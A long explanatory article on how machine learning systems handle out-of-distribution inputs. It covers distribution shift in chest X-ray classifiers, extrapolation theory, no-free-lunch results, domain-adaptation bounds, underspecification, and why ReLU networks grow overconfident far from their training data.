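# How AI systems handle inputs unlike anything in their training

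## What makes an input "out of distribution"?

A machine learning system learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by engineers. To build software that finds pneumonia on chest X-rays, engineers collect thousands of X-rays, attach a diagnosis to each, and run an algorithm that adjusts the software until its answers mostly match the diagnoses. Those X-rays come from particular hospitals in particular years. The *training distribution* is the mix of inputs that those sources produce, including how often each kind appears. An input is *out of distribution* (OOD) if the training distribution would produce it rarely or never. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use.

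These definitions are imprecise because someone still has to choose a threshold for "rarely" and decide which hospitals and years make up the distribution. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, warn that researchers use the term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) ambiguously, so people may believe they have made progress on OOD data when the progress holds only in limited cases.

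### Training and the assumption behind it

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called *parameters*, often millions or billions of them. During training, the network produces an output for an example whose right answer is known, and a *loss function* measures the error as a single number, which is larger when the output is worse. Calculus then gives the *gradient*, which is, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The algorithm moves every parameter a small step in the opposite direction, so θ(new) = θ(old) − η∇L, where θ is the parameters, L is the loss and η is the *learning rate*, which sets the size of the step. An *update* is any change to the parameters that comes from learning on one or more examples. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*,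 trained a pneumonia classifier with a variant of this method. They started with a learning rate of 0.01 and divided it by ten after each pass through the data that brought no improvement on a separate set of images.

A model is fitted only to its training examples. The usual reason to expect it to work on other data is the assumption that training data and future data are independent draws from the same distribution ("independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d.). As *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) explains, training minimises the average loss on the available examples, (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), but engineers care about the expected loss over the whole distribution. If the i.i.d. assumption holds, the average loss approaches the expected loss as n grows. If it fails, the average loss estimates the wrong quantity, and adding more examples from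 the same source will not fix that.

The standard check on a trained model rests on the same assumption. Zech and colleagues put 70% of patients into a training set, 10% into a tuning set and 20% into a test set. Such a test set measures how well the model performs on new patients at the same hospitals, but not at new hospitals. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* argues that developers of chest X-ray models often test on the population they trained on, and so overlook how badly performance drops elsewhere.

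### What changes when the classifier moves to a new hospital

Zech and colleagues used X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network in Indiana. Moving from one hospital to another can change P(x, y), the joint distribution of images x and diagnoses y, in several ways.

In *covariate shift*, the mix of images P(x) changes while P(y | x), the right diagnosis for a given image, stays the same. Patients averaged 63.2 years old at Mount Sinai and 46.9 at the NIH, so a model trained at one and used at the other receives chest images from older or younger patients than those in its training data.

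In *label shift*, the frequency of each diagnosis, P(y), changes while the appearance of sick and healthy lungs, P(x | y), stays the same. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images, against 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Suppose a shadow on the film is ten times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. By Bayes' rule, a Mount Sinai patient with that shadow has about an 84% chance of pneumonia, and an NIH patient with the same shadow about 11%. A model that learned the 84% figure will raise many false alarms at the NIH.

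In *concept shift*, the relation between image and answer changes for some other reason, typically because the answer has come to mean something else. Human curators labelled the Indiana images, whereas automated text-reading systems labelled the other two collections from radiologists' reports. If those procedures drew the line around "pneumonia" in different places, identical images would carry different labels. (Some authors, Tamang and colleagues among them, also count the arrival of entirely new categories as concept or "semantic" shift.)

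In practice, moving a model to a new site mixes all of these. Zech and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A model trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 on new Mount Sinai patients and 0.717 at the NIH. One trained at the NIH scored 0.750 there and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. Neither model's score fell significantly in Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, too few to rule out a sizeable drop.

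The model trained on both large hospitals together scored 0.931 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.815 on patients in Indiana. Part of the higher score had little to do with patients' lungs. A separate network could identify the source hospital of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images, and ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the X-rays, already gave 0.861. To test this explanation, the researchers built artificial groups of 20,000 patients that differed only in how pneumonia cases were balanced between the two hospitals. When the rates differed about tenfold, the score on those hospitals rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. The damage from a shift therefore depends on which regularities the network came to rely on during training, and a description of the two populations does not show which ones those are.

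### Gaps, edges, combinations and new kinds

Shift is a property of whole populations, but a single input can also be unusual, in ways that call for different remedies. The *support* of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives any probability at all. An input outside the support is out of distribution by any standard, but some inputs within it are too. For example, a bell curve of human heights gives some tiny probability to every number, so its support includes a height of four metres.

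An input can differ from the training data in several ways. If the training set covers patients aged 20 to 50 and 60 to 90, a 55-year-old falls in a gap, with known cases on both sides. A five-year-old is outside the range, so the data constrain the answer from only one side. An input can also combine familiar features in a new way, such as a patient with both a pacemaker and a collapsed lung when training included many examples of each but never both. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a dog in a raincoat, shown to a classifier trained on dogs on grass. They contrast it with a fox shown to a classifier that can answer only "dog" or "cat". The fox is a new kind of thing, so neither answer is correct.

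Whether an input belongs to a new category or is a new appearance of an old one can depend on the question the system must answer. The NIH and Mount Sinai images end in 2015 and 2016, before Covid-19 existed. A lung with Covid-19 is a new appearance of an old category for a system that must answer "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", but it belongs to a new category for a system that must name the infection.

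RVL-CDIP, a widely used collection of scanned documents in sixteen categories, shows how researchers can mistake familiar kinds of input for out-of-distribution ones. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) distinguishes between a document of a known category from a new source, which a classifier should still sort correctly, and a document that belongs to no known category. The audit found that later studies had used receipts and business cards as out-of-distribution test material, although the "budget" category contains receipts and the "resume" category contains business cards. The collection's creators had never published category definitions, so the later researchers could not have known this. Their tests would have penalized a classifier for correctly filing a receipt under "budget".

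The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) concludes that "distribution" must be defined for each application. An image classifier should tolerate new lighting but reject new kinds of object. A game-playing program that cannot transfer to other environments should decline to act in any environment that differs from the one it was trained in, even if only the lighting differs.

### Why nearly every input lies outside the training data

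Gaps and edges are easy to picture for age, which is one number. An X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels, the size Zech and colleagues used, is about 50,000 numbers. In many dimensions, "within the range" usually means inside the *convex hull*, the set of all weighted averages of the training points. In two dimensions, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Predicting for an input inside the hull is *interpolation*, and predicting for one outside it is *extrapolation*.

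Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new point almost never falls inside the convex hull of the training set. As a rough illustration, suppose each input consists of 3,000 independent measurements and the training set holds 1,000 examples. On any one measurement, a new input has a 2 in 1,001 chance of being higher or lower than every training example, and a single such measurement puts it outside the hull. The chance that this happens on none of the 3,000 measurements is (999/1001)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 400. Even then, the input may be outside the hull, because it can still lie beyond every training example on some weighted combination of measurements.

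Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. It says that a new point is likely to fall inside the hull of the training examples only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them. At d = 100, that is about eleven trillion examples. Photographs are far from evenly spread, so they also checked real data, including the internal features that a trained image network computes. For ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, 90% of test images fell inside the hull using ten of those features, 26% using twenty and 1% using thirty.

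An input can fall outside the hull of the training data and still be in distribution. The appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that the volume of a high-dimensional shape concentrates near its boundary, so even a new draw from the training distribution usually lands outside the hull of earlier draws. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) found most test points inside the hull in the last hidden layer of typical networks, just before the output. The two papers disagree about learned features, but both give reason to doubt that the hull predicts whether a model will get an input right. Bonnasse-Gahot found that closeness to training examples tracks accuracy better.

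### Novelty and surprise

*Novelty* is how much an input differs from past experience, regardless of what the system expected next. *Surprise* is how low a probability the system had assigned to what it then observed. For example, running into your dentist on a beach abroad is surprising, even though the dentist's face is not novel.

*Surprise and novelty in the brain* (Modirshanechi, Becker and colleagues, 2023) defines the difference mathematically. Novelty can be measured as −log of an observation's share of all past observations. Surprise also depends on a cue, here the place, and in its simplest form is −log P(observation | cue). If one in fifty of the faces someone saw this year was the dentist's, its novelty is 5.6 bits. If the chance of meeting that face on that beach was 1 in 10,000, the surprise is 13.3 bits.

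An input can also be fairly novel but unsurprising. For example, red squares and red circles might alternate for a long time before the pattern switches to blue squares and blue triangles. An observer can predict the second triangle from the blue square before it, even though triangles are still unfamiliar. The distinction also appears in neural activity. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe a mouse experiment in which a group of neurons in the visual cortex responded strongly to new images but not to familiar images that broke a predictable sequence.

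Training with the cross-entropy loss measures surprise directly. Zech and colleagues used this loss, as most classifiers and language models do. On a single example, it is −log of the probability the network gave to the right answer, which is the definition of surprise. Ordinary gradient descent therefore already tends to make larger updates on surprising examples, and novelty-weighted learning rules strengthen that tendency or add novelty to it. Novelty has no such built-in measure, and it depends on which features one compares. For example, a familiar photograph with altered contrast has new pixel values but the same content.

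### Accident and attack

The inputs described so far arise by accident, but others are made by someone who wants the system to fail. An attacker with access to the pneumonia classifier can compute gradients as in training, but with respect to the pixels instead of the parameters, and use them to find the small change δ that most increases the loss L(f(x + δ), y). The altered image may look identical to the original to a radiologist. It is very close to ordinary data, but the training distribution would practically never produce it.

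A new scanner also changes images, often by much more than an attacker would, but the changes are not aimed at the network's weak points. Protection against attacks therefore does not carry over to natural shift, or the reverse. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a robustness guarantee may require a threat model (a statement of what an attacker can change) that natural shift does not imply. A proof that covers tiny changes to each pixel does not apply when a hospital's scanner brightens the whole image by more than that. And because an attacker needs only one input that the network gets wrong, good average results at ten hospitals are weak evidence of protection against attacks.

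### The distribution of a language model

Someone can at least list the hospitals that supplied the pneumonia classifier's training data. A large language model, a network that learns to predict the next word, is trained on what *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) calls "Internet text", which outsiders can seldom inspect. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) observes that developers are often reluctant to disclose their corpora, so it is unclear whether a good test score reflects an ability or earlier exposure to the test.

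Disclosing the training data would not settle which inputs are out of distribution. *LMD3* (2024) uses a public corpus of about 3.5 billion text segments and applies a simple rule: a passage taken from the corpus is in distribution, and any other text is out. The rule is clear, but it makes almost every sentence a user types out of distribution, however ordinary. Any less strict rule needs a measure of similarity, and people can reasonably disagree about which measure to use.

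*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) faces the same difficulty with models that handle both images and text. Older tests used categories absent from training, but nobody can list all the categories in open-ended web data or verify that one is absent. *OODBench* uses a different criterion, which is whether training covered a thing's meaning well enough. It looks for objects that are incidental to a scene or appear in an unusual form, and selects candidates partly by how weakly other models connect the object with the image. Current models perform worse on the resulting 40,000 or so yes-or-no items, though selecting items this way would cause some drop by itself.

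Another approach is to give up scale in exchange for knowing what the model has seen. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a small model from scratch on machine-written stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, then adds typos to a chosen share of the words. The researchers therefore know what is new to the model and control how much of it there is.

A language model might be meant to match the distribution of its source text, match the distribution of desired outputs, or give the single best response, and *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (2025) treats these as separate goals. Suppose 60% of web pages answer some question correctly and 40% repeat a common mistake. A model that matched this distribution would be wrong 40% of the time, but a user wants the correct answer every time. A prompt can be familiar as text even when the behaviour the user wants in reply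 is rare in the training data.

Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *Which distribution were you sampled from?*, go further and deny that a true distribution exists, at least outside settings as stable as a roulette wheel. In a population of millions, for example, only three people might share some very favourable credit profile, and two of them might happen to have defaulted. The "true" default rate for that profile would then be two thirds, a figure that no sensible lender would use and that could change completely if the population covered twenty years instead of ten. They propose to start from a finite population, a definite set of cases that somebody has chosen, and to treat the training set as a sample from it. The classical mathematics barely changes: for the great majority of possible samples, error on the sample is close to error on the rest of the population. Whether an input is out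 of distribution then depends on the chosen population and how the sample was drawn from it. One can list that population for a hospital, but for a language model it would have to include the conversations people will have with it after release.

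## Can any learner be right about what it has never seen?

Suppose someone hangs weights of 0 to 10 newtons from a spring and finds that it stretches one centimetre per newton. If x is the weight in newtons and y is the stretch in centimetres, the straight rule, y = x, fits every measurement. So does the capped rule, y = the smaller of x and 10, which would be correct if a tabletop stopped the weight after 10 centimetres. For a weight of 20 newtons, the straight rule gives a stretch of 20 centimetres and the capped rule gives 10.

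Even a billion more error-free measurements between 0 and 10 would not help. Both rules would have zero loss on every one, and so would countless stranger curves that pass through the same points but give −300 at x = 20. If a learner outputs 20, it does so because its design favors that answer, through the family of formulas it can express, its starting parameters, and its update rule. Researchers call this built-in preference an *inductive bias*.

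### No free lunch

No inductive bias is right everywhere. The *no-free-lunch theorems*, a group of results from the 1990s, make this precise. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain them with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. A learner has tried six kinds and must predict the other two, which have four possible combinations of answers. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both kinds right under one combination, one right under two, and neither right under the fourth. Averaged over the four, its error is 1/2, the same as guessing.

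Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, applies the theorems to cross-validation, the common practice of holding back some data and choosing the algorithm that makes the fewest errors on it. "Anti-cross-validation" chooses the algorithm that makes the most errors. Averaged over all possible problems, the two methods do equally well on unseen inputs.

The obvious objection to the averaging is that treating all four answers as equally likely assumes that the six bowls carry no information about the other two, which makes learning impossible by definition. Wolpert replies that he uses the uniform average as a mathematical tool, without believing in it, and that anyone who trusts an algorithm must justify some other weighting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald respond that the burden of justification is his, since it is unclear what a probability over possible worlds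 would mean. They still accept that every algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. This claim is weaker and needs no averaging. In the spring example, a learner that answers 20 fails if there is a table, while one that answers 10 fails if there isn't.

Real problems are also far from typical of all possible problems. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure the simplicity of data by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. At most 1 in 512 random strings can be produced by a program at least ten bits shorter than the string, but the labels in most of the real datasets they tried compress well. Neural networks are also biased towards simplicity. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave higher probability to number sequences with short formulas, and so did untrained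 networks with random parameters. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, had already argued for a universal bias towards compressible explanations. Wolpert objects that such arguments assume a particular prior. They do, but that prior may be a good one.

A preference for simplicity explains why learning works at all, but it does little to help choose between the rules for the spring, because each takes one short line of code. Goldblum and colleagues also treat a learner's failure on some problems as a separate issue from its failure on out-of-distribution inputs.

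### A bound on error after a shift

A test set drawn from the training distribution gives a reliable estimate of a model's error rate on that distribution, whatever the true rule is. Suppose a model gets 5% of 10,000 randomly chosen test cases wrong. The probability that a test of this size gives a result more than two percentage points from the true error rate is below one in a thousand. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) points out that the inequality does not hold when the model moves to a different distribution.

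Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved what one can guarantee instead. For a classifier h that answers yes or no, a source distribution S that supplied its training data and a target distribution T where it will work,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ.

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the classifier's error rates on source and target. The divergence d depends on which rules the learner could have chosen. Take any two of those rules and compare how often they disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. Half of d is the largest such gap over all pairs. The last term, λ, belongs to the best shared rule, the single rule with the lowest source error plus target error, and equals that sum. (With finite samples there is a further term, which shrinks as the samples grow.)

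The bound follows from three facts. First, h's error rate on the target is at most the best shared rule's error rate there plus the rate at which the two disagree. Second, that disagreement rate is at most ½d higher on the target than on the source. Third, the two can disagree on the source only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their error rates.

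In the spring example, a learner could predict whether the spring will stretch beyond 15 centimetres, with training weights up to 10 newtons and test weights between 15 and 20. The straight and capped rules both give "no" for every training weight but disagree on every test weight, so half the divergence is 1. Source error is zero, and λ is also zero because one of the rules is right everywhere. The bound therefore allows a target error of up to 100%, which is correct but useless because no rule can have a higher error.

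An engineer can estimate the divergence d without any target labels by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better the classifier does, the larger the divergence. In the study by Zech and colleagues, the network that told the two large hospitals apart by their X-rays was almost never wrong. For a family of networks that includes that one, half the divergence is nearly 1, and the bound again allows almost total failure. Yet at the other hospital, the pneumonia model from Mount Sinai still did much better than chance, so a large divergence removes the guarantee but doesn't mean the model will fail badly.

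λ is harder to get at, because measuring it takes target labels. Ben-David and colleagues use the example of a spam filter that moves to a new user. If the old users reported newsletters as spam and the new one wants them, no single rule suits everybody, λ is large, and the old users' data alone cannot produce a good filter. Nor does a more flexible model escape the bound. Adding rules to the family can only lower λ, but it can only raise d. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds source error and a divergence term in bounds of this kind whatever the setting or algorithm.

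### Reweighting the training data

If only the mix of inputs changes (covariate shift), *importance weighting* looks like a complete fix. Suppose patients over 70 make up 10% of the training X-rays but 40% of those at the new hospital. Counting each older patient 0.4/0.1 = 4 times and each younger one 0.6/0.9 = 2/3 times makes the training set imitate the new hospital. In general, each example gets the weight p_test(x)/p_train(x), and the weighted average loss on training data then estimates the ordinary average loss on test data. (Weighting examples by their loss is a different technique with a different purpose.)

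This works only if p_train(x) is above zero wherever p_test(x) is. Suppose the spring's training loads are spread evenly over 0 to 10 newtons and its later loads evenly over 0 to 20. The densities are 0.1 and 0.05, so every training example gets a weight of one half. Loads above 10 newtons would need a weight of 0.05/0, which is undefined, and there are no training examples to apply it to. If the table is there and the learner chose the straight rule, the weighted estimate of its squared error is 0, while the true average is 16.7.

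Reweighting becomes unreliable when the training density is low, even if it isn't zero. If patients over 90 are 1 in 10,000 in training and 1 in 10 in use, each one in the training data gets a weight of 1,000, and the estimate depends on a few people.

### What would have to be true

Extrapolation therefore needs an assumption from outside the data. The mildest is smoothness, which Wolpert lists among the conventional priors. If the stretch never changes by more than one centimetre per newton, then the answer at 20 newtons is between 0 and 20 centimetres, since the nearest measurement is 10 newtons away. That range still includes both rules, and it widens with distance. Smoothness is also false at any threshold. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, give the case of an unknown mushroom that shares its features with edible ones.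 A smooth rule would class it as food, but a sensible forager leaves it alone. (That requires noticing that it is new, a problem with impossibility theorems of its own.)

A stable causal mechanism supports much bolder predictions. Someone who knows how springs work, and can see that there is no table, can safely predict 20 centimetres. But the mechanism can change, because a heavy enough load permanently deforms the metal. Knowing the mechanism's form may not be enough either. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, simulated an epidemic with a textbook model and then fitted that same model to the early case counts, so its form was exactly right. The model has two unknowns, a transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, and only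 that difference can be estimated from them. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 per day, but at the peak 30% of the population is infected in the first case and under 5% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues obtained fits that matched the early data identically but predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

Another approach is to look for invariant relations, which hold in every environment the data comes from. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin cancer that came to rely on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. If some clinics use ink and others don't, the link between ink and cancer varies from clinic to clinic while the look of a tumour stays the same, so a method that keeps only stable relations will ignore the ink. But it will use the ink if every clinic in the data marks lesions the same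 way, and a relation that holds in all of those clinics may still fail in a new one.

Finally, a new input may recombine familiar parts. Suppose one drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points, another lowers it by 5, and nobody in the data took both. If the effects add, taking both lowers it by 15 points. But the true formula might contain an extra term that is zero unless a patient takes both drugs. That term has no effect on any training example, so no amount of such data can show whether the term exists.

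### Equally good models that part ways

Training a large network selects one of an enormous number of rules that fit its data equally well. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from the ink problem. Ink improves predictions in the original clinics, so every well-trained copy should use it and fail in the same way elsewhere. Copies from an underspecified procedure fail in different ways, and which copy an engineer gets depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random steps in training.

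In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. On ordinary photographs from ImageNet, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. A larger network with more pre-training averaged 55.5% on the pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. On low-contrast images, however, its standard deviation was 1.9 points, compared with 0.8 for the smaller network, so scale raised accuracy but did not eliminate the variation between copies.

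In these tests the seed mattered far less than the shift, which lowered every ResNet copy's score by dozens of points. In a medical test, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease and tried them on a type of camera absent from training. On the four familiar cameras, two copies' confidence matched their accuracy almost equally well, but the two behaved quite differently on the fifth. Only 287 images came from that camera, though the extra variation was larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.007). This result is more awkward for anyone who has to approve a product, because a hospital that tested both copies on its existing cameras would have had no reason to prefer either.

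### Unknown unknowns, and what evolution does about them

Testing a system on a new camera helps only if someone thinks to include that camera. Lehman and colleagues argue that *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns to act in ways that earn more numerical reward, leaves unforeseen situations out of its formal setup. They draw on the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where one can put probabilities on the outcomes, from uncertainty, where one cannot. For example, before the wheel existed, nobody could have estimated the probability of its invention.

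The usual setup, a *Markov decision process*, has a set of states, the available actions, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and the rewards. The agent maximises the expected value of R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where γ is a discount factor below 1. An expected value requires a probability for everything that can happen, and researchers normally assume that the agent will work in the environment it trained in. Discounting also gives distant events little weight. With γ = 0.99, a disaster 1,000 steps away counts about 1/23,000 as much as one now. Many extensions add noise or train the agent on a range of tasks, but a researcher still has to specify the noise or the range. Lehman and colleagues call this strategy "anticipate-and-train".

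They contrast it with evolution, which they call "diversify-and-filter". Many lineages develop different ways of living, and each one's adaptations create new situations for the others. Anything about an organism can change, including how it learns, and failure counts no matter how late it happens. Their main example is the zebra mussel, which reached North America's Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s and outcompeted native species in waters where it had not evolved.

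The criticism of the formal setup is sound but limited. The evidence from evolution is weaker, because the survivors are a selected sample. The mussels are famous because they thrived and clogged water pipes, but species that died on arrival got little attention. Most lineages that ever lived are extinct. If 1,024 lineages each had an even chance of surviving any given catastrophe, whatever their traits, about one would be left after ten catastrophes. That lineage would have survived all ten by luck, and its chance of surviving the eleventh would still be one half.

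Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that luck plays a part, but hold that the filter favours robust lineages overall. That is true if robustness is a lasting trait. If half the lineages survive each catastrophe with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.5, more than 99% of the survivors after ten catastrophes will be of the hardier kind. Their chance of surviving the eleventh depends on whether it requires the same traits as the first ten. Assuming that it does is an invariance assumption, which can fail just as the one about ink can. Trilobites lasted for over 200 million years before they died out, in a decline that Lehman and colleagues attribute to predation by better-adapted species such as early jawed fish. The no-free-lunch theorems apply to evolution too, and most of the many lineages it produces die out.

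Diversity protects life as a whole but not every species, so it offers little protection to a company that deploys one model. Lehman and colleagues note that hundreds of self-driving cars running the same software could all fail in the same rare weather. A mixed fleet would help only if its members differed in the right ways. Changing the random seed is not enough, since all 50 of D'Amour's networks did badly on pixelated images. Lehman and colleagues propose training many different solutions to the same ordinary tasks and discarding those that fail on unusual test cases, but people or language models would still have to think of those cases.

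## What does a neural network output when an input is unfamiliar?

A neural network produces an output for any input in the right format, however unfamiliar. Two findings about its outputs far from the training data seem to conflict, but they hold for different kinds of unfamiliar input. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a common kind of classifier assigns nearly 100% confidence to its answer once an input is far enough from the data. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that predictions on unfamiliar inputs often move towards the best guess one could make without seeing the input.

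### Straight lines beyond the data

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input by adjustable *weights*, adds adjustable constants called *biases*, and passes each result through a simple fixed function. A standard choice is the *rectified linear unit* (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying and adding give only straight lines, so the output can bend only where some unit switches between zero and a positive value. With one input and one output, the graph of a ReLU network is a chain of straight segments. Training places the bends where they help fit the data, and beyond the last bend the output continues along a straight line forever.

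In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on y = x² for x between −3 and 3. The curve's slope at x = 3 is 6, so beyond that point a ReLU network continues roughly along the line y = 6x − 9. At x = 4 the line gives 15, close to the true value of 16. At x = 6 it gives 27 instead of 36, and at x = 30 it gives 171 instead of 900.

Networks built from other units extrapolate differently. Sigmoid units flatten out for large inputs of either sign, and a network built from them levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the largest value in its training data was 9. A single GELU unit, a smooth relative of ReLU used in many language models, is flat on one side only. But 14 of 15 trained GELU networks were not flat on either side, because some units rose to the right, others rose to the left, and each group dominated the output on the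 side where it rose. One of these networks gave about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, while the right answer at both points is 40,000.

Sometimes the straight line is correct. In the spring example, a ReLU network would probably continue the straight rule, which is right if there is no table. It could represent the capped rule just as exactly, but no measurement shows the bend. Rocha and colleagues say a network can extrapolate exactly only if the true rule consists of straight pieces and all its bends lie within the training data. They conclude that networks cannot extrapolate most laws of interest. That is fair if answers must be exact at any distance from the data, but an approximate answer close to the data can be enough, as in a forecast for a day slightly hotter than any on record.

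### Why confidence can grow with distance

A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, called a *logit*. The *softmax* function turns the logits f₁, f₂, … into probabilities using the formula pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σ exp(fⱼ). The largest probability is the network's *confidence*. With two classes, the confidence depends only on the gap between the logits and equals 1/(1 + exp(−gap)).

Hein and colleagues start from the fact that with many inputs, the straight segments become flat-sided regions. Within each region, the logits follow a single linear formula, f(x) = Vx + a. There are finitely many regions, and each is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it outwards in a straight line. The input can't return to a region it has left, so after finitely many crossings it stays in one region. There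 the logits are αVx + a, and the gap between the top class and any other grows in proportion to α, apart from a constant.

If there are two classes, the constants cancel, and an input beyond the last bend has a logit gap of 1, the confidence is 73%. Ten times as far out in the same direction, the gap is 10 and the confidence is 99.995%, though the network has no more evidence for that class than before. The proof fails only if two classes have linear formulas that differ only by a constant, which hardly ever happens in a trained network.

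A common correction for overconfidence divides all logits by a constant, the *temperature*. With a temperature of 10, the confidence at the distant point falls to 73%, but it rises to 99.995% at ten times that distance. A different architecture, such as a *radial basis function* network, does help. In this network, each training example adds an amount to the logits that shrinks toward zero with distance from that example. Far from every example, all the logits are close to zero, so each of K classes gets a probability near 1/K.

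The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. The researchers therefore multiplied random noise by increasing factors until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Many of the resulting pixel values exceeded the maximum. After the researchers lowered those values to the maximum, at least about 99% of the images still received over 95% confidence. At a factor of 8.1, however, about seven in eight pixel values end up at the maximum, so the image is mostly white static.

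Real images from outside the training classes had a milder effect. The CIFAR-10 network averaged 94.9% confidence on new photographs of its ten classes, 80.0% on pictures of house numbers and 73.8% on classrooms. Confidence on the last two groups was still far too high, since none of the ten classes could be the right answer.

Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give every class equal probability on noise, including the nearby noise images that produced the highest confidence. Average confidence on images of house numbers fell from 80.0% to 26.3%. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble the training set more closely, it was still 76.4%. The theorem still applied to the retrained network, which became 99.9% confident when inputs were scaled up by a median factor of 45.3.

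### Drifting towards a blind guess

Kang and colleagues define the *optimal constant solution* as the single output that gives the lowest average training loss if the network must ignore its input. For cross-entropy loss, this output gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data, such as 10% each for ten equally common classes. For squared error, it is the average training label.

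The constant that a network reverts to can be a confident answer. Only 1.2% of the NIH's chest X-rays showed pneumonia, so a classifier that was trained on them and reverted completely to its constant would give every unfamiliar X-ray a 98.8% chance of being free of pneumonia.

The proposed explanation is that a trained layer's weights respond strongly to a small set of patterns, which familiar inputs tend to contain. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns less well, so the layer passes smaller numbers to the next one, and the shrinkage compounds over several layers. The biases don't depend on the input, so they keep their full size. Suppose a network chooses among ten classes, and the right class normally has a logit 5 above the others, which gives 94% confidence. If the input's contribution shrinks to a tenth, the lead falls to 0.5 and the confidence to 15%. If the contribution vanishes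 and the biases favour no class, each class gets 10%.

Measurements on networks for digits and small photographs fit this account. As the researchers rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, the activations (the numbers that units produce) shrank in the later layers, and a smaller share of what remained lay in the directions the weights respond to. The researchers also computed the networks' output when a late layer received only zeros, and it was close to the optimal constant.

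*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) traces the blind guess stored in the biases to the start of training, when bias terms drive networks towards average outputs. Under squared error, for example, the average gradient on an output bias is proportional to the average prediction minus the average label, so a network can reduce its loss by matching the average label before it has learned anything about individual inputs. Later training can move the biases again. Kang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified two-class network, the final bias depends only on the training examples that the network separates least clearly. It therefore matches the overall class frequencies only if those examples have the same mix of classes as the full training set.

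The main experiments covered eight datasets. Networks trained on photographs received sketches, artistic renditions or corrupted images, and a skin-image network received pictures of patients from other countries. Others met new subtypes of known categories, such as unfamiliar breeds, or product reviews by new customers. The more easily a separate classifier could tell test inputs from training inputs, the closer the main network's predictions generally came to the optimal constant. The pattern held for image and text networks and for three loss functions. (The reviews deserve less weight, because the researchers kept only those that the network had misclassified, and networks tend to be less sure of such cases anyway.)

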